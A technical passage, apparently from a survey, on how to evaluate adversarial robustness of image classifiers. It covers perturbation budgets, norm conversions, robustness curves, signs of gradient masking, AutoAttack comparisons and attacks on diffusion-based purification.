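*RobustBench* took the budgets for its leaderboards from earlier papers. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) write in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* that, as far as they know, nobody had given reasons for the customary values. *SORA* (2026) still uses 8/255 on all but one of its datasets, in line with "all previous works".

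A tester could instead derive the budget from a rule. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) searches for the smallest budget at which an undefended model's accuracy falls below 1%. This gave 0.024 (about 6/255) under l-infinity and 0.78 under l2. The usual CIFAR-10 budgets are about 30% higher than this under l-infinity and 36% lower under l2, so by this standard the usual l2 budget of 0.5 is the milder test. However, the figures depend on the model and the attack, and the rule doesn't account for what a person would see.

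### Does the true label survive?

Papers that do give a reason usually say that the change should be hard to see, or that the image should keep its true label. The second condition is weaker, because a change can be visible without altering the true label. *SORA* cites both when it lowers its budget to 3/255 for grayscale medical images. *RobustBench* requires only that the label stay the same.

A large enough budget lets an attacker change an image's correct label. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker who can move every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly gray, but the label can change at budgets well below that. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) tried to change the digit that people see in MNIST images. A program made some of the changes, guided by the closest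 image of another digit, and one of the researchers made others by hand. Forty people then labeled the images. The table shows the share of images for which at least 70% of the raters agreed on a new digit.

| l-infinity budget | Made by the program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

A model that keeps its original answer on such an image counts as robust but is wrong. One MNIST network had a proven robust accuracy of at least 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the program's 100 images at that budget, it returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the raters on only 63% of the images. On the hand-made images, it agreed with the raters 12% of the time. The proof is mathematically correct, but the budget allows changes that turn one digit into another.

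For CIFAR-10, *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) describes changes of 16/255 as barely detectable and classes as unrecognizable from about 30/255. These figures come from informal inspection of the paper's PGD images, not a study with human raters. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), the paper behind Bartoldson and colleagues' leading network on RobustBench, found that some images no longer clearly showed their original class after attacks at 8/255. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labeled the 2,629 attacked images that the network misclassified. An image counted as valid if two of the four labeled it correctly, or if one person did so with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of these, the network and most of the human raters made the same mistake, because the attack had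 produced what looked like an object of another class.

Removing the invalid images would raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The attack may not have caused all 727 invalid images, since the paper's figures imply that the human raters also mislabeled more than a tenth of the unaltered versions. There were also only three raters, and they had a stake in the result because they came from the team that built the network. Still, the result suggests that 8/255 is already near the limit for very robust networks. An attack on such a network often has to add real features of another class, whereas a weaker network may fail on changes that look like faint noise. This could also explain why the 2021 paper found so little effect at 16/255.

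The dataset also limits the budget. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest l-infinity distance between two images of different classes, and got 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. A classifier has to give up some accuracy or robustness once the budget reaches half this distance, rather than the full distance, where they place the limit. At half the distance, an image midway between the two originals is within the budget of both, and it can have only one label. The limits are therefore 0.44, about 34/255 and about 9/255, so a budget of 8/255 is just under the limit for the traffic signs.

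Even these limits can be too high, because a change within them can produce a convincing image of another class, even if that image isn't in the dataset. A budget of 0.3 on MNIST is well below the limit of 0.44, yet the raters saw a different digit in a fifth of the images the program produced at that budget.

### Converting between the norms

On an image with d values, a perturbation within an l-infinity budget of ε can have an l2 length of up to √d · ε. An l2 budget of ε, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by ε/√d. The table applies these formulas to the usual budgets. The l2 budget for MNIST is less settled, so its row uses the 1.5 from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*.

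| Dataset | Values per image | l-infinity budget | l2 length if every value changes fully | l2 budget | Change per value if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.40 | 1.5 | 13.7/255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 | 3 | 2.0/255 |

Each budget allows changes that the other forbids, even though the l-infinity budgets look larger here. An l2 attacker doesn't have to spread the change evenly, so on CIFAR-10 an l2 budget of 0.5 allows a change of 0.5 to a single value, about 16 times the l-infinity limit of 8/255. The same l2 budget allows a change of 8/255 to only 254 of the 3,072 values, while the l-infinity budget allows it to all of them.

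Robustness in one norm guarantees some robustness in the other, but too little to be useful at these values. If no l2 change of up to 0.5 fools a CIFAR-10 model, then no l-infinity change of up to 2.3/255 does either, but the usual l-infinity budget is 8/255. Robustness to l-infinity changes of up to 8/255 guarantees robustness to l2 changes only up to 0.031, a sixteenth of the usual l2 budget.

Which attack does more damage depends on how the model uses the pixels. As in the two-pixel example, an l-infinity attack reduces a linear classifier's margin in proportion to the sum of its absolute weights, and an l2 attack reduces it in proportion to their Euclidean length. At the CIFAR-10 budgets, the l-infinity attack is 3.5 times as strong as the l2 attack if all the weights have the same size, and about 2.8 times as strong if they are random Gaussian numbers. If the classifier relies on a single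 pixel value, the l2 attack is 16 times as strong as the l-infinity attack. Training a linear model against l-infinity attacks pushes it to reduce the sum of its absolute weights. It can do so by relying on fewer pixels, which helps an l2 attacker.

Robustness to attacks under one norm transfers unevenly to the other. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) tested an ImageNet network trained against l-infinity attacks, which kept 29.7% robust accuracy at an l-infinity budget of 4/255 but only 1.0% at an l2 budget of 3. A CIFAR-10 network trained against l2 attacks kept 70.4% at an l2 budget of 0.5 and 30.1% at an l-infinity budget of 8/255. Another CIFAR-10 network, trained against l-infinity attacks, had higher robust accuracy under l2 (58.6%) than under l-infinity (51.5%).

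Robustness can also appear to transfer from one norm to another because the attack is weak. Mądry and colleagues reported that their l-infinity-trained MNIST network stayed quite accurate under l2 PGD even at a budget of 4.5, which they thought allowed changes that could confuse people. Square Attack later reduced the same network's accuracy to 2.4% at a smaller budget of 2.5, as described earlier.

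### Traps in reported budgets

Two papers can give the same budget and mean different things, or give different numbers for nearly the same one.

- Some papers round 8/255 to 0.031, as Croce and Hein did in their test of Atzmon and colleagues' defense. The exact value is 0.03137, so the rounded budget is about 1% smaller. On a model that loses six points of accuracy for each additional 1/255, the difference is about half a point. It matters more if the attacker must save the image with whole-number pixel values, because 0.031 then allows a change of only 7.
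- Pixel values may run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255. Mądry and colleagues' paper uses both scales, with a budget of 0.3 for MNIST and 8 for CIFAR-10. An l2 budget changes with the scale too, so 0.5 becomes 127.5.
- Many networks first subtract a mean from each pixel value and divide by a standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 0.25 and the code applies a budget of 8/255 after this step, the attacker can change the original pixel by only 2/255. The model then looks much more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues standardized each CIFAR-10 image separately, and with such a network the same mistake would give every image a different budget.
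- A paper may report an l2 change as a root mean square, which is the l2 norm divided by √d. On CIFAR-10, an l2 norm of 0.5 is a root mean square of only 0.009.
- An l2 budget also depends on image size. Spread evenly, a budget of 3 changes each value by 2.0/255 at 224 × 224 pixels but by 1.5/255 at 299 × 299.

Researchers can avoid all five problems by stating the norm, pixel scale and image size, and by measuring the finished adversarial images against the originals before any preprocessing.

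### Why one budget can mislead

A robustness curve shows robust accuracy at every budget instead of one. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed it as a replacement for single-budget measures, and Dong and colleagues also plotted their results against the budget. Most papers at the time did not. Risse and colleagues reviewed 22 robustness papers from three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 and found that 12 tested a single budget and only 5 examined a wide range.

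Their own comparison of small CIFAR-10 networks shows that testing with a single budget can hide information. The table gives robust accuracy under PGD for four kinds of training.

| l-infinity budget | Adversarial training | Training for provable robustness | Large-margin and adversarial training | Large-margin training for several norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 62% | 57% | 58% | 46% |
| 4/255 | 32% | 43% | 37% | 26% |
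| 8/255 | 8% | 27% | 16% | 9% |

Adversarial training is best at 1/255 and worst at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also prove that rankings can reverse like this for any choice of test budgets. For any two finite, non-overlapping sets of budgets, they construct data and two classifiers such that the first classifier is more robust at every budget in one set and the second is more robust at every budget in the other.

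A curve of accuracy against budget can also show that a defense is fitted too closely to the budget used to test it. Training may move decision boundaries only just past that budget. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, trained at an l-infinity budget of 0.3, loses accuracy sharply soon above 0.3. A test at 0.3 alone would not distinguish it from a network whose accuracy declines gradually.

### Minimum-norm attacks

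A fixed-budget attack such as PGD has to run again for every point on a curve of robust accuracy against budget. A minimum-norm attack such as FAB searches for the smallest change that fools the model, so one run gives the whole curve. Suppose the smallest changes it finds for five images have sizes 0 (the model was already wrong), 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 1.1. Robust accuracy is then 60% at a budget of 0.3, 40% at 0.5 and 20% at 1.0. Each size is an upper bound on the true minimum, so the curve is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

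*Adversarial Frontiers*, published in July 2026, combines several minimum-norm attacks, including APGDmin, a version of APGD that shrinks the allowed distance after each success and expands it after a failure. Scionis and colleagues ran every attack, with targeted runs and random restarts included, on 20 robust CIFAR-10 models and 10 robust ImageNet models, using 1,000 images per model and norm. For each image, they recorded the smallest change that any attack found, and they call the resulting curve the attack frontier.

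They score an attack by the area under its curve, A. Let F be the area under the frontier, and R the area of a rectangle as high as the model's accuracy without an attack and as wide as the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The score is

(R − A) / (R − F).

If R is 0.090, F is 0.040 and A is 0.041, the score is 0.049/0.050, or 98%. An attack that matches the frontier everywhere scores 100%.

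Scionis and colleagues build their ensemble greedily, as AutoAE does, adding whatever raises the average score most per additional query. Forward and backward passes each count as a query, so a gradient step counts as two. The resulting ensembles use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries per image. Each extends the one before, so a tester can start with the smallest and continue if necessary. Scionis and colleagues chose the attacks using 17 models and tested the ensembles on the other 13. The next table compares the 12,000-query ensemble with AutoAttack on those 13 defenses. The last two rows of the table use the usual budgets.

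| | l-infinity | l2 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score over the whole curve, ensemble | 99.57% | 99.56% |
| Average score over the whole curve, AutoAttack | 99.23% | 97.14% |
| Ensemble at least as good over the whole curve | 10 of 13 | 12 of 13 |
| Ensemble at least as good at the usual budget | 5 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Ensemble's average robust accuracy at the usual budget, compared with AutoAttack | 0.2 points higher | 1.5 points lower |

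Under l1, which limits the sum of all the pixel changes, the ensemble did at least as well as AutoAttack over the whole curve on all 13. Increasing the number of queries from 4,000 to 12,000 raised the average score only slightly, from 99.29% to 99.57% under l-infinity and from 98.83% to 99.56% under l2.

The ensemble's clearest advantage is under l2, but none of the 13 held-out models was an l2-trained defense. The study's four CIFAR-10 models trained only against l2 attacks were all among the 17 used to build the ensembles. On those four, AutoAttack and the ensemble differed by at most 0.1 points at a budget of 0.5. AutoAttack therefore seems to do worse than the ensemble mainly when it tests a model in a norm the model wasn't trained against.

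The whole-curve comparison also puts AutoAttack at some disadvantage. AutoAttack tests one budget at a time, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten budgets and drew straight lines between the results. Errors from those lines could matter under l-infinity, where the average scores differ by only 0.34 points. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that the ensembles, which contain only white-box gradient attacks, can't reliably test defenses that mask gradients, while AutoAttack includes Square Attack for such cases.

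### How much do rankings change?

When Scionis and colleagues ranked the models with AutoAttack at different budgets, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 defenses moved at least five places under l2. All 10 ImageNet models moved at least two places under l-infinity.

Some of these changes in rank reflect tiny differences in robust accuracy. At an l2 budget of 0.5, five of the CIFAR-10 models scored between 64.2% and 65.8% under AutoAttack, a spread of 16 images in 1,000, so a model could move four places within this group without any meaningful change. Other reversals involve much larger differences. At the same budget, a network by Wang and colleagues had 70.3% robust accuracy under the 12,000-query ensemble, compared with 58.9% for one by Maini and colleagues that was trained against l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks together. At larger l2 budgets, Maini and colleagues' network overtakes it.

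The paper introduces the Defense Optimality Index to rank defenses without choosing a budget. For each image, it takes the largest distance that any model in the pool withstood, and it draws a best-case curve from these distances. A model's index is the area under its own curve divided by the area under the best-case curve. Under l-infinity, a CIFAR-10 network by Gowal and colleagues ranks first with an index of 87.7%, ahead of one by Cui and colleagues with 83.8%. At a budget of 8/255, however, Cui and colleagues' network leads by 67.9% to 66.7%. Gowal and colleagues' network ranks 16th of 20 under l2.

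The index still depends on a choice of budgets. It gives equal weight to every budget up to the one at which the best-case curve reaches zero, which depends on the models in the pool. This range may include budgets large enough to change the true label of many images, so a model's high index may come partly from ignoring real changes of class. Someone who cares only about small perturbations would need to cut the curve off at a smaller budget.

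### The case for a fixed budget

Testing at one fixed budget takes less compute than measuring a curve across budgets. Under l-infinity, AutoAttack averaged between 192 and 6,691 passes per image on the held-out models, depending on how robust they were, and repeating it at ten budgets would take far more. The largest ensemble produces a whole curve but allows 12,000 passes per image. Risse and colleagues, who favor curves, concede that producing them for large models and datasets takes a great deal of compute.

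A shared budget also makes results comparable. RobustBench can rank more than 120 evaluations only because all the models on a leaderboard are tested with the same budget. If researchers chose their own budgets, they could pick the ones that made their defenses look best.

The strongest argument for a fixed budget is that most defenses are built for one. *RobustBench* tests models under the threat model used in their training, and repeats Nicholas Carlini's criticism of an earlier benchmark that used other threat models and excessively large changes. Risse and colleagues' table has the same weakness, because at least one of its models appears to have been optimized for 2/255, and a low score at 8/255 doesn't refute a claim of robustness at 2/255.

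These arguments support reporting accuracy at a standard budget, but they don't justify omitting accuracy at other budgets. A tester can run AutoAttack at the standard budget and at the budget for which robustness is claimed, then use a minimum-norm attack to plot how quickly accuracy falls as the budget grows. Results at budgets where people no longer recognize the original class should not count toward a ranking, though a very large budget is still useful for checking that the attack works.

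## What does each pattern of results say about a defense?

A tester who runs several attacks on one model at the same budget can compare the results to see whether an attack failed. Athalye and colleagues list five results that working attacks should not produce and treat them as signs of masked gradients. They say the list may be incomplete.

### Five warning signs

One sign is that a single-step attack such as FGSM breaks more images than PGD. PGD recomputes the gradient after every step, so it should do at least as well. If it doesn't, it has probably got stuck at a local maximum of the loss. But PGD can also do worse than FGSM because its steps are too short, as in the tests on tabular data described earlier. The tester should therefore check the step size before attributing the result to the model.

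Black-box attacks should not beat white-box attacks, because a white-box attacker has more information. When they do, the white-box attack is probably relying on misleading gradients. A small gap is weaker evidence of this than a large one. For example, Square Attack beat the gradient attacks by two points on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network, although Athalye and colleagues believe that adversarial training doesn't obfuscate gradients. If the white-box attack does better, that is only weak evidence that the gradients are sound, since a black-box attack can fail for other reasons, such as noise added by the defense. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) tests several such defenses with Bandits.

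An attack with no limit on its budget should break every image. At an l-infinity budget of 1, the attacker can replace the image with any other, including one that the model already assigns to another class. If robust accuracy stays above 0%, the attack is failing to find adversarial examples that exist. This test is valid only if the attack can use the larger budget, and twenty steps of 2/255 can change each pixel by at most 40/255.

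Random sampling should not find adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget. If sampling finds none either, the tester learns little, because adversarial examples can fill a tiny share of the allowed region. If they filled one millionth of it, 100,000 points would miss them all about 90% of the time. The test can also give a false alarm on a randomized defense, which may mislabel even an unaltered image at least once in that many runs.

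Finally, a much larger budget should break many more images, because the larger region contains the smaller one. If it doesn't, the attack may again be taking steps that are too short, or it may already have broken every image at the smaller budget. A model trained at one budget can also lose little accuracy up to that budget and then lose it quickly above it, as Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network does.

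A defense can show none of these signs and still have masked gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample and objects that researchers had begun to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. *MPD-SGR* (2025) still uses the five tests to conclude that its defense for spiking neural networks doesn't obfuscate gradients. Units in these networks send all-or-nothing signals, so gradient attacks need a substitute for the signals' derivative, and a poor substitute could weaken all of those attacks at once. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) also criticizes checklists for giving mostly yes-or-no answers, and proposes measuring how strongly a model masks its gradients.

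### Four models under AutoAttack

The next table shows four CIFAR-10 models from Croce and Hein's 2020 evaluation. The budget is 8/255, or 0.031 for Xiao and colleagues' model.

| Model | No attack | APGD, cross-entropy | Targeted APGD | Targeted FAB | Square Attack | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
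| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Chan and colleagues | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |

On Mądry and colleagues' network, accuracy under the three gradient attacks differs by less than half a point, while Square Attack is about eight points weaker. Combining all four lowers accuracy by only 0.24 points compared with the strongest single attack. These results don't suggest that any attack failed, so 44% is a plausible estimate of robust accuracy, though still an upper bound. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) also found Square Attack weaker than APGD and FAB on its adversarially trained networks.

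The results for Pang and colleagues' model point to a problem with the loss. APGD on cross-entropy lowers accuracy by only about four percentage points, while targeted APGD lowers it to zero. An untargeted attack on the DLR loss left accuracy at 0.49%, so changing the loss matters far more than targeting. Atzmon and colleagues' defense shows a milder version of this pattern.

The DLR loss can also fail. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) attacked a defense that rejects suspicious inputs. APGD reduced robust accuracy to 2% with cross-entropy but only to 20% with DLR. The model often gave all classes nearly the same score, which made the denominator of the DLR loss extremely small.

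Xiao and colleagues' model is k-winners-take-all, the defense with the jagged loss surface. A better loss is not enough to test it. Targeted APGD lowers robust accuracy almost eight points further than APGD with cross-entropy, and Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, lowers it another 12 points. FAB breaks no images. Croce and Hein explain that the classifier is discontinuous, so its gradient is a poor guide to nearby points. The gradient is still of some use. Of the 10,000 images, the gradient attacks broke 194 that Square Attack missed. As described earlier, more restarts of Square Attack lowered robust accuracy well below 18.50%.

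Chan and colleagues' model has almost no robustness, yet its accuracy is still 71.43% under Square Attack and 58.13% under FAB. A tester who ran only those two attacks would greatly overestimate its robustness. The model also passes the black-box test, because both APGD attacks lower its accuracy about 70 points further than Square Attack does. Passing that test suggests that a model's gradients are usable, but the model can still be very easy to fool.

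In the full list of 25 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, APGD on cross-entropy left robust accuracy more than ten points above the combined result on seven models. Square Attack beat APGD on cross-entropy on five of those seven and on none of the other 18. The black-box test therefore gave no false alarms but missed two models, on which APGD on cross-entropy overestimated robust accuracy by 22 and 30 points. Comparing APGD's results under the two losses would have identified all seven, though this is partly because targeted APGD largely determines the combined result.

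### How much does a gap reveal?

When a black-box attack beats a white-box attack, the white-box result is off by at least the gap between them. Thermometer encoding is a good example. In a ten-entry version of the code, entry k is 1 if the pixel value exceeds k/10 and 0 otherwise. Values of 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere.

Combined with adversarial training, the encoding kept 80% accuracy under its developers' white-box attack. Adversarial examples made on an ordinary adversarially trained model lowered accuracy to 67%, even though they were made without any information about the defended model. The white-box attack had therefore clearly failed, and the 80% figure was at least 13 points too high. Athalye and colleagues' BPDA attack lowered accuracy to 30%, which showed that the figure was at least 50 points too high.

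For the backward pass, they replaced entry k with x − k/10, limited to the range from 0 to 1. For 0.66, the first six entries become 0.56, 0.46 and so on down to 0.06, each with a derivative of 1. The attack can then pass the loss gradient back to the pixel. (Their paper says that rounding these numbers down gives the original code, but it takes rounding up.)

In the same comparison, a model adversarially trained without the encoding kept about 50% accuracy. The encoding therefore made the model less robust, probably because its developers trained the encoded model against a weak attack.

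*Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) suggests that high white-box accuracy with fair black-box accuracy indicates a mixture of masking and real improvement. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training fits this description, but the two accuracies don't show how much of each. Pang and colleagues' model has 0% robust accuracy, even though its 89.48% accuracy under cross-entropy APGD and 35.82% under Square Attack might also suggest a mixture.

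### Separating randomness from bad gradients

If EoT-PGD beats ordinary PGD, random variation was hiding useful gradients, and the tester should increase the number of draws until the accuracy stops falling. If the two attacks do equally well, either the gradient from a single draw is already good enough or the gradients are wrong on every draw. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* reports that 1,000 steps and 10 restarts made little difference against its defense and that gradient attacks beat Square Attack, and says this confirms the absence of gradient masking. These results are evidence against masking, but Popovic and colleagues' counterexample shows why they can't rule it out.

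Another test is to run PGD on a version of the model with fixed randomness. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* compares this attack with PGD and EoT-PGD on the random model. If only the images made on the fixed version fool the random model, EoT-PGD probably needs more draws or better settings. If PGD can't fool even the fixed version, randomness is not the only obstacle.

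*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted the loss around an image and found an extremely jagged surface. Using the same random preprocessing every time made the surface much smoother, but a significant local minimum remained. Averaging over the random preprocessing could therefore deal with only part of the problem.

A failed Bandits attack can't rule out masking either. *2-in-1 Accelerator* (2021) tests a defense that randomly changes the numerical precision of the network's calculations. The attacks are AutoAttack, Bandits and a version of PGD that averages the outputs at every precision. The defense raised accuracy under Bandits by 5 to 24 points, which the paper takes as evidence that the defense doesn't obfuscate gradients. But the warning sign is Bandits beating PGD on the same model, which can happen even if the defense improves accuracy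 under Bandits. The random changes may also have disrupted the small differences in loss that Bandits measures.

EoT-PGD can be stronger than AutoAttack against such defenses. *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) adapted both attacks to its whole defense and found the lowest robust accuracy with EoT-PGD.

### Automatic checks

Pintor and colleagues propose six indicators for finding failures in the attack's own records. With these, an evaluator can find a problem without running a second attack.

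| Indicator | What triggers it | Suggested fix |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The input gradient is zero, or the program can't compute it | Use BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | At 100 random points very close to the image, the loss differs from its original value by an average of at least 10% | Average gradients over random draws or nearby points |
| Silent success | The attack finds an adversarial example but returns a later image that the model labels correctly | Keep the best image found |
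| Incomplete optimization | The last 10 steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the best loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
| Transfer failure | The image fools a substitute model but not the real defense | Include the whole defense in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | The attack fails even with an unlimited budget | Change the loss |

Suppose the best loss starts at 0.5, reaches 1.97 after 90 steps and ends at 2.0 after 100. The last 10 steps account for 0.03 of the 1.5 improvement, or 2%, so the attack needs to run longer. Pintor and colleagues found the silent-success error in the PGD code of Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks, four widely used libraries.

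Pintor and colleagues tried the indicators on seven defenses with flawed evaluations, using 100 images for each. Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator. Robust accuracy was between 32% and 95% under the original attacks and 9% or less under the corrected ones. For one ensemble of networks, just raising the number of PGD steps from 10 to 100 lowered robust accuracy from 48% to 0%. Two models with sound evaluations triggered no indicators. However, the thresholds were chosen using these same models, so the indicators may separate good and bad evaluations less clearly on other models.

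The 9% was for k-winners-take-all, whose original figure was 67%. Two indicators still triggered after the corrections, which suggested that a stronger attack could do better. The attack mentioned earlier, which used 100,000 gradients per image, did succeed on every image tested.

The unlimited-budget test is harder to interpret. Pintor and colleagues found that it triggered on all six recent robust models they checked, including Carmon and colleagues' model, and they call all six evaluations unreliable. But an attack can get stuck far from the original image and still search effectively within the 8/255 limit. A triggered test is a reason to try another loss, but it doesn't show the reported accuracies are wrong. Pintor and colleagues also warn that a stronger attack may succeed even when no indicator triggers.

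### From pattern to next test

In this table, one attack beats another if it leaves lower robust accuracy on the same images at the same budget.

| Pattern | Likely cause | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM beats PGD | Steps too short, or PGD stuck at a local maximum | Check the total step length, then run APGD with restarts |
| One loss beats another by a wide margin | A flat or misleading loss | Rescale the logits and try a third loss |
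| Square Attack beats every gradient attack | Masked gradients | Plot the loss, use BPDA or average over nearby points, and give Square Attack more restarts |
| Bandits beats PGD | Masked gradients, or PGD stuck at poor local maxima | Restart PGD, change its loss, and run Square Attack |
| PGD beats Bandits | The expected order, or a defense that disrupts queries | Rely on the white-box result, and repeat Bandits without added noise |
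| EoT-PGD beats PGD | Randomness | Keep doubling the number of draws |
| EoT-PGD and PGD both fail | Real robustness, or gradients that are wrong on every draw | Fix the randomness, use BPDA, and try transferred examples |
| Transferred examples beat white-box attacks | A failed white-box attack | Adapt the attack to the defense, and use a more similar substitute |
| Some images survive an unlimited budget | Steps too short, or a search that gets stuck | Lengthen the steps, then change the loss |
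| The attacks show none of these patterns | No failure that these tests can detect | Build an attack for this particular defense |

Bandits can beat PGD on masked gradients because its longer probes can detect changes in the loss that the derivative doesn't reflect. But it can also beat a single run of PGD mainly because PGD needs more restarts, as it did in the l2 tests on Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network.

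### A randomized defense from 2026

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, test a network of artificial oscillators that influence one another and start from a random state on each run. They pretrain it to predict one altered view of an image from another, and use no adversarial training. The table gives the network's results on CIFAR-10 with an l-infinity budget of 8/255.

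| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.81% |
| EoT-PGD, 10 steps | 79.80% |
| EoT-PGD, 20 steps | 77.90% |
| EoT-PGD, 50 steps | 76.51% |
| EoT-PGD, 100 steps | 76.10% |
| AutoAttack for randomized defenses | 76.63% |
| Square Attack | 81.81% |
| PGD examples transferred from a ResNet-50 | 70.59% |

EoT-PGD used 5 draws per step and 5 restarts, and AutoAttack used 20 draws. The AutoAttack figure is an average over five separately trained networks. There is no Bandits result, but Square Attack serves the same purpose.

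Most of these results look reassuring. More attack steps lower the accuracy, EoT-PGD and AutoAttack give nearly the same accuracy, and Square Attack is weaker than both. Habibi and colleagues point out that if Square Attack were stronger than the other two, it would be a typical sign of gradient masking.

The transferred examples are evidence against this. Under l-infinity, they were made without using the defended network, yet they lowered its accuracy about six percentage points further than AutoAttack did with full access. Transferred examples were also stronger under l2, where accuracy was 78.52% against them and 82.11% against EoT-PGD. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge the l-infinity result and say that stronger adaptive attacks might lower the accuracy further.

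A white-box attacker could also use the transferred images, so the network's robust accuracy is at most about 70.6%. That is slightly below the 71.29% that Habibi and colleagues list for the best earlier randomized defense under AutoAttack, which they claim to beat by 5.34 points. The ranking is uncertain because the earlier defense might also do worse against transferred examples. Going from 50 to 100 EoT-PGD steps lowered accuracy by only 0.41 points, so the curve had almost leveled off, but at an accuracy above the 70.6% bound.

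The pretraining may weaken the gradient attacks. Without it, the oscillator network's accuracy is lower under AutoAttack (64.98%) than against transferred examples (67.05%), as expected. Pretraining raises accuracy by 11.65 percentage points under AutoAttack but by only 3.54 against transferred examples.

Robustness also depends heavily on the size of the oscillators. With four-dimensional oscillators instead of two-dimensional ones, accuracy on unaltered images rises to 92.06%, but robust accuracy falls to 0.03%. Habibi and colleagues suggest that two-dimensional oscillators restrict the network in a way that makes it robust, but they may instead make its gradients harder to use. To help decide between these explanations, a tester could create adversarial examples on the four-dimensional network, where gradient attacks work, and try them on the two-dimensional one. Because the two networks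 are similar, these examples may transfer better than those from the ResNet-50. A tester could also fix the oscillators' starting state and attack the resulting deterministic network. If PGD still failed there, more random draws alone would be unlikely to make the attack succeed.

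## Which defenses pass these attacks and are broken later?

Defenses that pass PGD or AutoAttack and later fail usually have gradients that take a lot of computation or point in the wrong direction. Diffusion purification is the main recent example. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (Nie, Guo et al., 2022) introduced DiffPure, a well-known version. It cleans each image with a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images a little at a time, and then passes the result to an ordinary classifier.

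### What the added noise does

DiffPure starts by adding noise. It turns the image x into

√a · x + √(1 − a) · e,

where e is Gaussian noise and a is a number between 0 and 1. It then removes the noise in many small steps. For l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-10, a is about 0.90 and there are 100 steps. Relative to the image, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.17 on the 0 to 1 pixel scale, more than five times a budget of 8/255.

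Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of adversarial images closer to that of clean ones. But the proof doesn't show that the two are close at the noise level DiffPure uses. If an attack changes every pixel value by 8/255, the change has an l2 length of 1.74. The noise in the direction of that change has a standard deviation of 0.17, about a tenth of that length. Someone who had both the original and the adversarial image could tell which one a noisy copy came from with less than one error in a million. The noise therefore doesn't erase the attacker's change. More noise would hide it better, but would also remove what makes the picture recognizable.

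### Why exact gradients are hard to get

A white-box attack has to compute gradients through all 100 denoising steps, each of which runs a large network. The usual method keeps every intermediate value in memory until the backward pass, so memory use grows with the number of steps. The noise is also random, so the attacker has to average over many draws. EoT-PGD with 200 steps and 20 draws would take 400,000 denoising steps per image, plus the backward passes. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) estimates that such an attack would take one high-end GPU almost ten days even with only 30 network calls per purification. *DiffAttack* (2023) also lists vanishing and exploding gradients as obstacles.

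Attackers have tried four ways around the memory limit:

- BPDA ignores the purification on the backward pass and treats it as the identity function.
- The adjoint method computes the gradient by solving a second equation backward through the denoising process. It needs little memory, but its accuracy depends on the numerical solver.
- A surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker can then compute exact gradients, but for a slightly different defense.
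- Checkpointing saves only the image and the noise at each step, then reruns each step when the backward pass reaches it. This gives the exact gradient. For 100 steps on a CIFAR-10 image, the saved data take up about 2.5 megabytes.

BPDA works badly on diffusion purifiers because they are not close to the identity function. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* found that they change even clean images substantially, whereas blurring and JPEG compression leave images mostly intact. BPDA's results can be misleading, as Lee and Kim found when they tested three versions of GDMP, another diffusion defense. The first has no guidance, and the other two steer the purified image toward the input using mean squared error and a measure of structural similarity, respectively. BPDA left robust accuracies of 75.2%, 75.6% and 74.0%, while EoT-PGD with surrogate gradients left 38.4%,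 24.1% and 6.9%.

### DiffPure's falling accuracy

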